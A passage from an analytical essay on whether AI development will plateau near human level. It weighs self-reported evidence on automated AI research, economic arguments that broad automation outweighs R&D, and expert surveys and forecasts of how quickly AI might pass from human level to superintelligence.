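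Both the index and the judgment about speed are self-reported, and the evidence behind such claims can be weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February conclusion about whether its model could replace junior researchers relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that almost everything the public knows about automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release. It concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check some of its figures.

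### Whether the money follows research or ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote Mechanize's essay on inevitability, think people pay too much attention to research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs across the economy, even after AI exceeds people at every relevant task.

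American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimate that private research and development accounted for 0.2 percentage points of this and public research for about the same, together 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from workers having more equipment, and much of the rest from factors such as better management and learning on the job. American companies and governments spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. Erdil and Barnett reason that the way to create the most value is to automate the work the economy spends the most on.

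Companies also keep only part of what their research is worth, because others copy the results. And a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks. An American survey of occupations lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judge that AI could do only six of them, and only one of the five most important, by abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples or directing a study. They expect AI to have taken over many routine jobs by the time it can do all these tasks.

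They are also sceptical about the research loop. If progress depended only on researchers' effort, they think an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would be about as likely as not. But progress also requires experiments. If AI developers are as limited in replacing experiments with thought as American manufacturers are in replacing workers with machines, the explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

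Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies would make more money from systems that can browse the web, use office software and finish standard tasks than from models that reason like a Nobel Prize winner. This gives developers reason to improve AI's weakest skills until it can do whole jobs, which fits the view that human-level systems are enough. However, the revenue would pay for more chips, and Erdil and Barnett expect progress to come mainly from more computing and AI to eventually outperform people at almost everything. Revenue from broad automation may therefore fund AI beyond human level even if few customers ask for it.

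*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a forum post, takes the opposite view of what developers want. It argues that every company seriously trying to win the AI race wants to automate AI research, and that other work matters for now only because it raises money. Spending gives this some support, since most of Anthropic's computing budget goes to training, research and internal use. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, though it didn't give the starting share.

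These accounts are largely compatible, since ordinary work can bring in most of the revenue while research determines who has the best model to sell next year. Erdil and Barnett's point about copying applies less to AI research than to most other research, because a company can use its own model before anyone else sees it. It still applies to some extent, because open models catch up within a few months of release. A developer that finds a better training method may keep the benefit for a year or lose it almost immediately.

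### How long AI might stay at human level

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level don't show how long it will stay there. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 could think it will take another fifty years to go far beyond it, while someone who expects it in 2070 could think that will take a month. Only forecasts of the time between human-level and far-superhuman AI are directly relevant to whether development will level off.

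The best-known survey question about how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it comes from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence". In 2012 and 2013, they asked several groups of AI experts to assume that AI can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate the chance that it would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years. AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016 and 2022, but about the step from AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people to AI that is vastly better than people at all professions.

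| Survey | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years | Median year for an even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 10% | 75% | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% | 2059 |

The typical expert therefore thought a jump within two years was possible but unlikely. Müller and Bostrom's group of highly cited AI researchers was more doubtful, with medians of 5% for two years and 50% for 30 years. In the 2022 survey, the median answer left a 40% chance that AI would take more than 30 years to go from human level to vastly better than people, or would never do so.

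The questions didn't mention customers or investment, so each expert had to assume something about them. An expert who answered 60% may have thought that going further would be technically hard, that nobody would pay for it or that governments would forbid it. AI researchers also aren't necessarily good forecasters, and the surveys predate the results of 2026.

AI Impacts also asked researchers about a tenfold increase in the rate of technological progress. In both rounds, the median estimate was a 20% chance within two years of human-level AI and an 80% chance within 30 years. The researchers considered very fast progress more likely than AI vastly better than people. This would make sense if many of them, like Hanson, thought that large numbers of human-level systems would be enough to transform the economy.

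The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, expected a much shorter interval in its AI 2027 scenario of April 2025. Its median forecast was about a year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. A superhuman coder is an AI system that does the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply. It may still be worse than people at many other jobs, so the time from human-level AI, as defined here, to superintelligence would be even shorter. The group has since revised its forecasts.

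To get that figure, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would take to make each advance, then shortened the time according to how much AI would speed up the research. They didn't consider what customers would pay. The forecast assumes a developer that wants to go further and can afford to, which was plausible for a company in a close race. It therefore estimates how quickly a determined developer might get beyond human level, but can't show that incentives lead there. The forecast also depends heavily on the strength of the research loop. If k is 0.56, as the most generous reading of Anthropic's survey implies, AI would help but wouldn't compress decades of research into a year.

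Tom Davidson's influential forecast, "What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds" (2023), models companies that spend more on AI as it becomes more useful. He expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it, and thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year. But Davidson assumed the growth in spending, so his model doesn't show whether investors will still want to pay for more once AI can do every job.

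Two other forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues cite are about the research loop, not the interval. In a 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system could start the loop, but Clark's forecast doesn't cover how much better the successor would be.

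How long AI takes to pass through the human range also affects how much demand can matter. If it takes a year, a developer will have to decide whether to continue before it has a full year of sales to learn from.
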